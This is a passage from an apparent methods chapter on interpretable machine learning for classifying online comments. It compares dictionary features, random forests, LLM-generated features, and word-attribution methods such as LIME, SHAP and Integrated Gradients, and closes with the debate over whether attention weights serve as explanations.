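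This result may not hold for other constructs or against newer classifiers. When Dobbrick and colleagues repeated the exercise on the sentiment of tweets, using the AFINN sentiment dictionary, the full-text methods had a clearer advantage. Their neural network was a convolutional network that processes three words at a time, and they did not test a fine-tuned transformer or a prompted model.

Better weights seem to account for less than half of the gain, although Dobbrick and colleagues attribute the gain to them. Linear regression on the ten categories, which changes only the weights and adds a constant, reached .30 in English. The forest reached .68 with the same input because it can also use thresholds and combinations of categories. For example, tentative words could raise the predicted score only in comments that also contain exclusive words, which no set of ten weights can express.

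The learned weights are still informative, because they contradict the theory. In the regression on the English comments, if the weight of long words is set to −1, the weight of exclusive words is as high as +21. The formula had given long words +1 and exclusive words −1. The gap is so large partly because the share of long words varies over a much wider range, so each percentage point counts for less. The reversed signs are harder to explain. Owens and Wedeking, who derived the categories for a study of US Supreme Court opinions, treated words like "but" as shutting out other interpretations. In an online comment, "but" probably more often introduces a second viewpoint, which coders reward with a 3.

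### Shuffling one category at a time

A random forest has no single weight for a category, so Dobbrick and colleagues measured the importance of each one by permutation, a method that the statistician Leo Breiman described in 2001. It works as follows:

1. Train the forest and measure how well its predictions match the coders' scores.
2. Take one category, such as exclusive words, and shuffle its values among the comments. Each comment keeps its own values for all the other categories but gets the exclusive-word percentage of a randomly chosen comment.
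3. Run the same forest on the altered data, without retraining it, and measure the match again.
4. Record the loss in performance as the importance of that category, put the original values back, and repeat with the next category.

The more the forest relies on exclusive words, the worse its predictions get after the shuffle. This gives a global explanation of the forest rather than a local explanation of a single prediction.

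At least seven of the formula's ten categories, including exclusive words, long words, negations and causal words, were among the most important features in both languages. So were some features the formula lacks, such as punctuation, words per sentence, quantifiers and words about jobs. Dobbrick and colleagues see the overlap with the formula as evidence that the classifier is close to the theory, and thus as further validation of the classifier.

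That conclusion is too generous. Permutation importance shows that exclusive words affect the forest's predictions, but not whether they raise or lower the score, and the regression weights suggest that their effect is the opposite of what the theory predicted. Someone who looked only at the ranking would see the theory's categories near the top and could easily miss this.

Overlapping categories can also distort the ranking. The word "but" belongs to two LIWC categories, exclusive words and conjunctions. If a researcher shuffles one category's values, the other still carries much of the same information, so both can look less important than "but" really is. Dobbrick and colleagues warn that importance values are comparable only within one forest, that no cut-off separates important from unimportant categories, and that the ranking may differ in other datasets.

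### Readable inputs and an unreadable forest

Dobbrick and colleagues call their method glass-box machine learning, a term they take from Rai (2019). The inputs are transparent, because anyone can look up which words count as tentative, but the forest's use of them is harder to follow. A person can read one small decision tree, but a forest usually averages the predictions of hundreds. It fails Lipton's simulatability test, since nobody could work through it by hand. Permutation importance summarizes a model that is too large to read, so in Rudin's terms the forest is opaque, though its inputs are well chosen.

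The linear regression is much easier to read than the forest but much less accurate. Using all LIWC categories, it reached correlations of .52 in English and .60 in German, against the forest's .70 and .71. A squared correlation gives the share of variation that a linear relation accounts for, so the regression accounts for 27 percent of the variation in the English scores and the forest for 49 percent. The regression still takes some care to read because its dozens of categories overlap, and correlated inputs can have misleading weights.

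M5P deserves more attention than Dobbrick and colleagues give it. Using only the ten theoretical categories, its single tree with regressions at the ends reached .64 and .62, close to the forest. Whether a person could read the tree depends on its size. Rudin complains that the usual tree-growing algorithms add questions one at a time without looking for the best overall tree, and may use 200 conditions where 5 would be as accurate. Nobody has yet tested this claim properly by measuring how accurately a deliberately small tree scores integrative complexity.

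### Why the classifier leaves out length

Dobbrick and colleagues removed word count from their classifier's features, although longer comments tend to be more complex and including it would have improved the match with the coders. They wanted to measure complexity from a comment's content, so that a long rant with a single viewpoint would still get a 1. They also expected a classifier without word count to work better on other data. Twitter limits the length of posts, for example, so a classifier that relied on length would rate Twitter users as simpler thinkers than Facebook users partly because of the limit.

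This is a clear advantage of named features. Nobody could have deleted length so easily from a neural network trained on full text.

Yet deleting the column doesn't remove all information about length. If exclusive words make up 1 percent of a comment, the comment must have at least 100 words, because one word in a shorter comment would be more than 1 percent. A forest with many such percentages can learn to separate long comments from short ones, which a linear regression can't easily do. Some of the forest's large lead over the regression may therefore come from length. Researchers could test this by comparing the forest's predictions with the coders' scores among comments of similar length.

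### A weight for every word

Some classifiers have weights that a person can read without further analysis. Naive Bayes, one of the oldest, compares how often each word occurs in uncivil and civil training comments, and multiplies the ratios as if words occurred independently of one another.

Suppose that 30 percent of the training comments are uncivil, so the odds that a comment is uncivil before reading it are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Suppose also that "idiot" is ten times as common in uncivil comments as in civil ones, "you" is 1.5 times as common, and the other words are equally common in both. For "You are an idiot", the classifier multiplies these numbers to get odds of 0.43 × 1.5 × 10 = 6.4, or a probability of 0.87. These numbers explain the label because the classifier used nothing else.

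Naive Bayes ratios also behave differently from the weights of a logistic regression. If "fake" and "news" always occur together in the training comments, Naive Bayes gives them the same ratio, so it can't give them the misleading weights of 5 and −3. But it counts the same evidence twice. If each word is three times as common in uncivil comments, the pair raises the odds ninefold.

A classifier with readable weights can still mislabel text. With the same invented ratios, "I felt like an idiot when the bill came" has a 0.81 probability of being uncivil and gets that label. The classifiers in *Detecting Impoliteness and Incivility in Online Discussions* made the same kind of error, even with dictionary features.

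Dictionaries probably worked better for integrative complexity than for incivility because complex comments contain many ordinary words that signal complexity, such as "but", "because" and "perhaps", while incivility often depends on how a writer uses one particular word. Stoll (2023), in *Machine Learning for the Automated Content Analysis of Incivility in Online Discussions*, a dissertation that includes the Facebook study, also notes that some forms of incivility are harder to identify than others. Stoll co-wrote a 2019 competition entry that used a German version of BERT to detect offensive language.

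Researchers still use classifiers with readable weights where single words provide much of the information needed to label a text. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), for example, labels a text by the sign of a sum of word weights.

### Fake hotel reviews and tensor decomposition

*Unmasking Machine Learning With Tensor Decomposition* (Oh and Park, 2025) recommends another readable method to communication researchers. Its example uses 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, half of them genuine and half invented by paid workers.

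A tensor is a table with more than two dimensions, here the reviews, 18 LIWC categories such as articles and pronouns, and the type of review (genuine or fake). After rescaling each category to run from 0 to 1, Oh and Park apply an algorithm called PARAFAC2. It approximates the table of reviews of each type, X, as a product of three smaller tables:

X ≈ A · C · Bᵀ

The method looks for a few factors, patterns of categories that vary together. A holds the strength of each factor in each review, B the strength of each category in each factor, and C the strength of each factor in each type of review. (The raised T swaps B's rows and columns.) With four factors, each category has four numbers in B, and each type of review has four numbers in C. Oh and Park calculate the distance between a category's numbers and a type's numbers, and treat a shorter distance as a stronger link.

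Of the 18 categories, only pronouns in general, personal pronouns and "I" were closer to the fake reviews than to the genuine ones, perhaps because people who invent reviews want to seem close to the reader. But the differences were tiny. For all pronouns, the distance was 9.5034 to the fake reviews and 9.5272 to the genuine ones.

The distance measure may cause much of this. In Oh and Park's example, the four numbers for genuine reviews are 3.64, 1.50, 2.69 and 3.62, and those for fake reviews are 3.90, 1.49, 3.44 and 3.24. A category unrelated to any factor would have four zeros, putting it 5.99 from the genuine reviews and 6.31 from the fake ones, so the method would count it as a sign of a genuine review. The dot product (multiplying the paired numbers and adding the results), which Oh and Park mention as an alternative for future work, would give such a category a zero for both types.

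The method also doesn't label new reviews, so it isn't a classifier in the usual sense. It describes two groups of reviews whose type is already known. Oh and Park report no accuracy for it, and the 81 percent they mention is the accuracy of an earlier classifier. They also say the software they used doesn't guarantee a unique solution. A table of average percentages for the genuine and the fake reviews would be easier to read and would answer much the same question.

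### Features written by language models

LIWC's categories are fixed, so researchers have to write new ones when the categories don't fit their construct. Language models can now do some of this work. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024) had a model propose a small number of features and calculate their values for each text. These features predicted about as well as the much longer lists of numbers from SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text. Human users considered most of the features relevant to the task.

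Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, add a feedback loop. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, writes ten yes/no questions to use as features, based on the label names and some labelled examples. Haiku then answers the questions for every text, and a logistic regression learns a weight for each answer. The program gives Haiku the classifier's errors, the share of texts with each label that got a yes on each question, and the accuracy lost when each feature is removed. Haiku writes a revised set of questions, and the program keeps it only if accuracy improves. The method is related to concept bottleneck models, in which every prediction passes through a layer of named concepts.

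The final features for sorting online comments into seven emotions included words expressing worry, such as "nervous" and "scared", rhetorical questions, and hostile forms of address such as "you people". The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Task | Word counts | First set of features | Revised features | Direct labelling by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four news topics | 80.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
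| Seven emotions | 31.3 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| Credit risk | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

On news topics, the readable features scored about eight points lower than direct labelling. On emotions they scored 2.3 points higher, but each test used only 100 texts, so the lead amounts to about two texts. An accuracy of 41 percent would also be too low for most research. The features did clearly better only on credit risk, where the input is a set of financial figures written out as text. When the model labelled applicants directly, it classed about 80 percent as risky, although only half were. The larger models of 2026 might change all these results.

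Each yes or no is also a label from an opaque classifier. A reader can see that hostile address has a certain weight, but not why the model found hostile address in a particular comment. Butler and colleagues warn that errors in these answers pass straight into the regression, and recommend checking the features separately from the final labels. The method helps social scientists most here, because coders can check ten narrow questions one at a time and see which ones the model gets wrong. The prompt also rules out features that require subjective judgement and calls for features that record the presence of specific words, phrases or names, so many of them are again short word lists.

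*ACT* (2025) uses a decision tree in place of the regression. At each branch, a language model answers a plain-language question about the text, and the answer determines the next question. A reader can follow a text from the first question to its label. So far, the method has handled only two labels at a time, with accuracy the paper describes as competitive.

Language models can also find features by comparing texts. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, show a model two texts at a time and ask how they differ and which has more of each quality. A second request groups the answers into shared features, and a statistical model turns the verdicts into a score for every text on every feature. When the language model mentions a feature, the probability that it names the first text is

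1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(d + b)))

where d is the true difference between the two texts on that feature and b is the language model's preference for whichever text comes first. If b is 0.2 and the texts don't differ at all, the first text still wins 55 percent of the time. The method estimates b from the data, so this bias doesn't end up in the scores.

Arnaudo and colleagues tested the method on 200 artificial cover letters in which they had planted known qualities, such as years of experience. It recovered all the qualities that mattered for the job, while a model given all the letters at once missed some and merged others. On debates from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, the discovered features predicted persuasion about as accurately as established methods.

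All of these methods need a language model during scoring, so the results can shift if the provider changes the model. The *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this. It scores English texts on 15 dimensions from theories of persuasion, such as evidence, politeness and urgency, divided into 55 smaller features. The team used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to suggest additional words for some of its word lists, had human annotators filter the suggestions, and then froze the lists. Anyone who runs the same version on the same text should get the same score and can trace it to particular words or patterns.

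The index also handles repetition better than the complexity formula, in which every matching word counts equally. The score for most of its features is 1 − e^(−0.5r), where r is the number of matches per 100 words or punctuation marks. Two matches per 100 give 0.63 and eight give 0.98, so each repeated "because" adds less. But the score rises quickly in short texts. A single "because" in a ten-word comment counts as ten matches per 100 and gives 0.99, whereas one in a 200-word comment gives 0.22. Gong and colleagues developed the index for arguments, and in one-line comments it would mostly measure whether a word occurs at all.

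## Scoring the words behind a single prediction

A program can estimate how much each word of a comment pushed a classifier's prediction up or down, even when nobody can read the classifier's parameters. These estimates, called word scores, are local explanations. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) describes SHAP and LIME as the two most widely adopted methods for producing them.

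SHAP and LIME need only the classifier's output, so a researcher can apply either method to a commercial service whose owner keeps the parameters private. A program alters the comment, runs the classifier again and compares the predictions. The output should be a number, such as a probability, because a bare label often stays the same when one word changes.

A very short comment is enough to show how the methods work and why they disagree. Suppose that a reader sums up a minister in two words, "not stupid", and that an incivility classifier gives these probabilities:

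| Text | Probability of "uncivil" |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.1 |
| "not" | 0.1 |
| "stupid" | 0.9 |
| "not stupid" | 0.3 |

The classifier has partly learned negation. "Not" changes nothing on its own, but putting it before "stupid" lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3. So "stupid" adds 0.8 on its own and 0.2 after "not". A method that gives each word a single number has to combine the 0.8 and the 0.2, and each method does this differently.

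### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one word, runs the classifier on the rest and subtracts the result from the original prediction:

- "stupid": 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2
- "not": 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6

Scoring every word in a 20-word comment takes 21 runs of the classifier, one on the full text and one with each word removed. A word's score measures how the prediction changes when only that word is removed. This is often what the researcher wants to know, and anyone with access to the classifier can check it.

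However, the scores can't be read as shares of the prediction. Here they sum to −0.4, although the comment scores 0.2 higher than an empty text. Leave-one-out also fails when several words carry the same signal. If "stupid idiot" gets 0.9 and each word alone also gets 0.9, removing either one changes nothing, so both insults score zero, as if neither mattered. This is a serious weakness for research on incivility, because angry people usually use more than one insult.

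### LIME: random deletions and a linear fit

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a classifier may be too complicated to describe as a whole but simple enough to approximate near one text. For text, the usual software works as follows:

1. List the distinct words of the comment. Choose at random how many of them to remove, then choose at random which ones, and delete every occurrence. Repeat this 5,000 times.
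2. Run the classifier on all the altered texts.
3. Give each altered text a weight that is larger the more it resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the presence or absence of each word, so that errors on texts with large weights count for more. The coefficients of this model are the word scores.

The weight in step 3 depends only on t, the share of distinct words removed:

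weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² ÷ 2ν²)

The bandwidth ν determines how fast the weights fall, and defaults to 0.25. At that value, a text that has lost a fifth of its words gets a weight of 0.91, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.02. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words in an explanation, because people can't take in hundreds of coefficients. They pick the most useful words in an extra step before the final fit.

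With only two words, a researcher can use all four possible texts and skip the random sampling. Suppose that "not stupid" has a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.25. The fit then looks for an intercept a and two coefficients, n for "not" and s for "stupid", that make this sum as small as possible:

(0.3 − a − n − s)² + 0.5 × (0.1 − a − n)² + 0.5 × (0.9 − a − s)² + 0.25 × (0.1 − a)²

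The solution is a = 0.37, n = −0.4 and s = +0.4. The linear model approximates the classifier poorly, even on four texts. It predicts 0.37 for the empty text, where the classifier gave 0.1, and −0.03 for "not", which is impossible for a probability. No linear model could do much better, because the effect of "stupid" depends on whether "not" is present.

A LIME score therefore estimates how much higher the prediction is, among texts similar to this one, when the word is present. The score depends on how much weight less similar texts get. If the weights fall faster, to 0.1 for the single words and 0.01 for the empty text, the scores become +0.25 for "stupid" and −0.55 for "not", close to the leave-one-out scores. If all four texts have equal weight, the scores are +0.5 and −0.3.

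The best argument for LIME is that it can help expose errors that test accuracy misses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it labelled 94 percent of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. The test messages came from the same collection, so the accuracy figure could not have revealed the problem.

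LIME can also fail without warning. The documentation of ELI5's *TextExplainer*, a Python version of LIME, recommends checking how well the linear model reproduces the classifier's output on altered texts it was not fitted to. In one demonstration, an artificial classifier assigned labels by whether the text contained the word "medication" and whether it had an odd number of characters. LIME found "medication" and missed the rule about length, but the linear model matched only 79 percent of the labels, which would have alerted a careful user.

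In another demonstration, the classifier relied on sequences of four or five letters rather than whole words. LIME, which deletes whole words, highlighted some words that looked sensible, and the linear model matched 92 percent of the labels. The fit looked acceptable because none of the altered texts tested how the classifier used parts of words. ELI5 can delete single characters, but it needed 50,000 altered texts to reach an 86 percent match.

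### What Mardaoui and Garreau proved about LIME

For several years LIME had no mathematical guarantee for text, even on classifiers simple enough to check by hand. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, supplied one. They proved that as the number of altered texts grows, LIME's scores settle near fixed values, which depend only on the classifier, the text and the settings. They also derived a formula for these values. When the bandwidth is large and the text is long, the score of a word is roughly proportional to

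(average prediction for altered texts that contain this word) − (the same average, taken over all the words)

So a word scores highly if the classifier gives higher predictions when that word survives the deletions than when a typical word does.

Three results about simple classifiers follow from the formula:

- If a classifier is a weighted sum of smaller ones, its LIME scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. The scores for a random forest are thus the average of the scores for its trees.
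- If a classifier only checks whether a particular word is present, LIME gives that word 1 and every other word 0. For decision trees built from such checks, the words that the tree uses get large scores and the others get scores near zero.
- If a classifier is linear, the score of a word is about 1.36 times the product of its weight in the classifier and its TF-IDF value, a word count that gives more importance to words that are rare in the collection.

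These are minimum requirements, since an explanation method that failed on a one-word rule would be useless for a transformer. LIME meets them, but Mardaoui and Garreau did not prove that it works on complex classifiers. Their analysis leaves out the step that selects a few words before the fit. Their result for linear classifiers assumes a very large bandwidth, although the result matched their experiments at the default setting.

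The guarantee is also weak for the sample sizes people use. The number of altered texts that the proof requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with e^(10/ν²). At the default bandwidth, the second factor alone is e^160, or about 10^69. In Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, 5,000 altered texts were enough for reviews with about 30 distinct words, so the requirement is far too strict in practice. Still, a researcher can't rely on the theorem to guarantee that two runs will agree, and Zia and Malik mention LIME's documented instability across repeated runs as a weakness. A researcher can easily check for this instability by running LIME several times with different random deletions.

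More runs don't help researchers choose the bandwidth, ν. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" had a negative score when ν was about 0.1 and a positive one when it was above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the value and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. Two researchers who explained the same label with different bandwidths could therefore disagree about whether a word counted for or against that label.

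### Shapley values and SHAP

In the 1950s the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to a comment, the method adds its words one by one, in every possible order, and records how much the prediction changes when each word arrives. The Shapley value of a word is the average of its changes. As a formula,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

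Here n is the number of words, S is any set of words that doesn't include word i, |S| is the size of that set, and f(S) is the prediction when only the words in S are present. The sum runs over all such sets. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the n words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

"Not stupid" has two possible orders. If "stupid" comes first, it raises the prediction from 0.1 to 0.9, and "not" then lowers it to 0.3. If "not" comes first, it changes nothing, and "stupid" then raises the prediction from 0.1 to 0.3. The averages are

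- "stupid": (0.8 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = +0.5
- "not": (−0.6 + 0) ÷ 2 = −0.3

The Shapley values sum to 0.2, the difference between the comment's 0.3 and the empty text's 0.1. They also give credit to repeated signals. In "stupid idiot", each insult gets +0.4, whereas leave-one-out gave both zero.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this idea. They considered all methods that explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number per input, and asked which of them have three properties:

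- Local accuracy: the starting value and the scores add up to the prediction.
- Missingness: an input that is absent gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the classifier changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its score does not fall.

Only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME with its usual weights does not, since its intercept and scores in the example add up to 0.37 while the classifier's prediction is 0.3.

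This proof, often taken as a reason to prefer SHAP, shows that the scores are unique once f(S) is defined, but there are several reasonable ways to define it. A classifier can't read a comment with gaps, so the program has to remove the gaps, fill them with a placeholder, or average the predictions over many possible replacements. Each choice leads to its own unique set of scores. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the average prediction over texts that share the known words, then approximate it because the exact average is hard to compute.

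The exact calculation is also slow. A 20-word comment has 2^20 subsets of words, so the classifier would have to run 1,048,576 times to explain one label. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, works on a sample of the subsets and fits a linear model as LIME does, but with different weights:

weight = (n − 1) ÷ (C × s × (n − s))

Here s is the number of words that remain and C is the number of subsets of that size. The fit must also reproduce the predictions for the empty and the full text exactly. With 20 words, a text with one word remaining or one word missing has a weight of 0.05, while a text with ten remaining words has a weight of about 0.000001. LIME at its default setting gives a text with one remaining word a weight of only 0.008. SHAP therefore gives much more weight than LIME to what a word does alone.

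The table compares the three methods on "not stupid".

| Method | "not" | "stupid" | Sum | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.4 | Change in the prediction if this word were missing |
| LIME-style fit | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0.0 | Average effect of the word's presence in similar texts |
| Shapley values | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 | The word's share of the difference from an empty text |

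The three calculations give different answers about which word mattered more: "not", a tie, and "stupid". Each calculation is correct, but the scores measure different things, so readers can't interpret the highlighted words in a paper unless it names the method and its settings.

### Integrated Gradients

A researcher who has the classifier's parameters can use software to calculate the gradient, which shows how fast the prediction changes when each of the numbers that represent a word changes slightly. The gradient at the comment itself can be a misleading score because predictions often level off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, which suggests that the input had no influence, although changing the input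 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path. The path starts from a baseline, which for text is usually a comment with every word's numbers set to zero, and leads in a straight line to the real comment. For input number i,

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) ÷ ∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the comment, x′ the baseline, F the classifier's prediction, and α the position on the path, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the comment. A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. A word's score is the sum of the results for all the numbers that represent it. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output.

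Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of the exact value. This takes far fewer runs than computing exact Shapley values. The user can also check the result, because the scores should sum to the difference between the predictions for the comment and the baseline. If they don't, the program needs more points.

The four probabilities for "not stupid" are not enough to calculate Integrated Gradients, because most of the path runs through points that correspond to no text at all. Suppose that n and s measure how far "not" and "stupid" have moved from the baseline, from 0 for absent to 1 for fully present. Both of these functions reproduce the four probabilities exactly:

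F = 0.1 + 0.8s − 0.6ns

G = 0.1 + 0.8s − 0.6n²s

On the straight path, n and s both equal α. With F, the average slope is 0.5 for "stupid" and −0.3 for "not", the same as the Shapley values. With G, the averages are 0.6 and −0.4. The two classifiers label every combination of these words identically, but their explanations differ because the method also depends on the classifiers' outputs at points between real texts.

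Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same function and baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of its two inputs. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, Integrated Gradients gives the whole value to x₁, because only x₁ limits the result, while Shapley values split it equally. They call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective.

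They also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to such claims, then proves four corrected versions. As with SHAP, a proof of uniqueness matters only to people who accept its conditions, and it doesn't show that those conditions suit a study of incivility.

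Küpfer and Meyer apply Integrated Gradients to a sentence from a United Nations speech whose speaker wants "lasting harmony, and not to go on with these endless wars". A small relative of BERT, trained to recognise sentiment, labels the sentence positive. "Not" gets the highest score, 0.76, followed by a dash at 0.27. "Lasting" gets 0.14 and "harmony" 0.05. They expected a human reader to pick "harmony" or "lasting", and take the result as a first sign that the classifier may need more fine-tuning.

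A classifier that understood the sentence would also depend heavily on "not", because without that word the speaker would be promising to continue endless wars. The score is compatible with both explanations, since it doesn't show which other words "not" acts on.

The squares of the scores in this example add up to 1, so the software must have rescaled them. Their total of 0.82 is therefore no longer the difference between two predictions, so the tutorial is wrong to compare it with the total for another sentence. But rescaling does not change the ranking of words within one text.

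### Unnatural texts, baselines and interactions

Calculating leave-one-out, LIME or SHAP scores requires running the classifier on texts that nobody would write. One altered text in the ELI5 documentation begins "As my kidney , isn' any can". The original is a message about kidney stones, to which a topic classifier had given a probability of 0.995 for medicine. Deleting the six words that LIME had highlighted lowered that probability to 0.376 and made Christianity the most likely topic, at 0.414. The drop supports the explanation, because the highlighted words evidently mattered. But the new top label shows that the classifier behaves oddly on mutilated text, and LIME fits its linear model to thousands of predictions on such text.

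Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same problem for tests that blank out parts of images. The prediction may drop only because the network has never seen anything like the altered image, and this effect is hard to separate from the effect of the missing part. With comments, a researcher can reduce the problem by replacing a word with a natural alternative, such as changing "not stupid" to "not rude", but this measures the difference between two words rather than the effect of one.

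The baseline matters because most scores measure a difference from it. Nobody posts empty comments, so a classifier's prediction for an empty text has little to do with incivility and could be almost anything. If the empty text in the example had scored 0.5 and the other three texts had kept their scores, the Shapley values would be +0.3 for "stupid" and −0.5 for "not". "Not" would then appear to be the more important word, even though the classifier would behave the same on real comments. Integrated Gradients has a similar problem because its baseline, a row of zeros, isn't a valid text. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this baseline by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small numbers, so zero is a natural way to represent "no information".

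Some versions of SHAP compare a comment with the average comment instead. For a linear classifier, Lundberg and Lee's formula then gives each feature a score equal to its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose "idiot" has a weight of 2.4, as in the logistic regression described at the start, and occurs on average 0.02 times per comment. A comment that contains it once gets +2.35 for the word, and a comment without it gets −0.05 for its absence. Absent words can have scores because the scores explain why the classifier's output for this comment differs from its output for a typical one.

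The most basic limitation of a list of word scores is that it cannot represent combinations of words. Suppose one classifier gives a comment a score of 1 if it contains both "you" and "idiot" and 0 otherwise, while another adds 0.5 for each of the two words. For the comment "you idiot", Shapley values give each word 0.5 with both classifiers. LIME also gives each word about 0.5 with both classifiers when a comment containing the two words is long and the bandwidth is large, according to Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas. The explanations are the same, but the first classifier gives "I felt like an idiot" a score of 0 and the second gives it 0.5. That difference matters if the codebook treats insults aimed at a person as uncivil and self-mockery as harmless.

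Researchers can calculate a score for each pair of words. For "not stupid", it would be 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.6, which captures the negation in one number. But a 20-word comment has 190 pairs, and more complicated patterns such as irony may depend on the whole comment. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic the network applies to them.

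A researcher with a million labels also has to decide which explanations to read. Küpfer and Meyer warn that reading only a few examples risks cherry-picking. They suggest sampling a fixed percentage of the clear cases and a larger share of those near the cut-off, where it is most useful to know what determined the label. Ribeiro and colleagues propose an algorithm that picks a small set of texts whose explanations cover the important words with little repetition. Either approach is better than searching for striking examples, but explanations of individual predictions still don't fully explain the classifier.

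Word scores can also be correct but plotted illegibly. Zia and Malik tested the standard SHAP and LIME plots on hate speech and offensive language in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which run from right to left. The scores were correct, but the plots reversed the words and, except in Hebrew, broke up their joined letters. Character-recognition software misread 82 to 98 percent of the characters in the labels, depending on the language. A popular fix made the Urdu plots worse. A 2026 update to the plotting software repaired the default plots for Arabic and Persian but broke the output for anyone who had already adopted the fix. Researchers who compare countries should therefore check the plots with someone who reads the language.

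### Attention weights as explanations

Attention updates a token's numbers using weights that add up to 1, and these weights also look like word scores. Software can print them without running the classifier again, and their name suggests that they show which words the classifier attended to. Many papers have published comments with the high-weight words highlighted. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether this highlighting explains anything.

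Jain and Wallace (2019) started the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word in both directions and then applies a single layer of attention. They argued that if attention explains predictions, the attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on sentiment, news topics, medical records and several other tasks.

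Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, and found that the two rankings agreed weakly. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup messages on hockey and baseball. Leave-one-out scores agreed about as poorly with attention but much better with the gradients. In a simpler network that does not mix information between words before applying attention, the tau between attention and gradient for film reviews rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that mixing causes the weak agreement. By the time a recurrent network applies attention, the numbers at the position of "stupid" also contain information from the surrounding words, so a large weight there doesn't necessarily reflect the word itself.

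They then changed the attention weights of trained networks while keeping everything else fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, and found them for many texts. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was". With both sets, the network gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive, so the highlighted "waste" is a less convincing explanation of the label than it looks.

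Exceptions included records of patients with diabetes, where a few telltale words decided the label and shifting attention away from them changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that gradients are not ground truth and that the trained network might be very unlikely to produce the alternative attention weights.

A few months later, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) also manipulated the attention weights of trained text classifiers and reached a milder conclusion. Larger weights tended to affect the prediction more, but in many cases they did not, so attention is a noisy and unreliable indicator of importance.

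Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied directly to Jain and Wallace. Their main objection was that a network computes its attention weights with parameters that were trained together with the rest. Someone who replaces the weights by hand, separately for each text, no longer has the same network, and has shown only that other numbers would fit. They added that attention can offer "an explanation" without being the only possible one. To make the question testable, they proposed four checks:

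- They forced all the weights to be equal. On the two news tasks, F1 hardly changed (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other), so attention did so little there that the tasks could not settle the argument.
- They trained the same network eight times from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway. On one sentiment task they varied little. On the diabetes records they varied a lot for patients without the disease, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternatives there less surprising.
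- They gave the weights from the recurrent network to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews its F1 was 0.905, compared with 0.863 with equal weights and 0.888 when it learned its own. The weights therefore contained some information about which words matter.
- They trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible. Such networks existed, but their weights differed less from the original ones than those Jain and Wallace had constructed. When the simpler network used the weights of such an imitator on film reviews, its F1 fell to 0.700.

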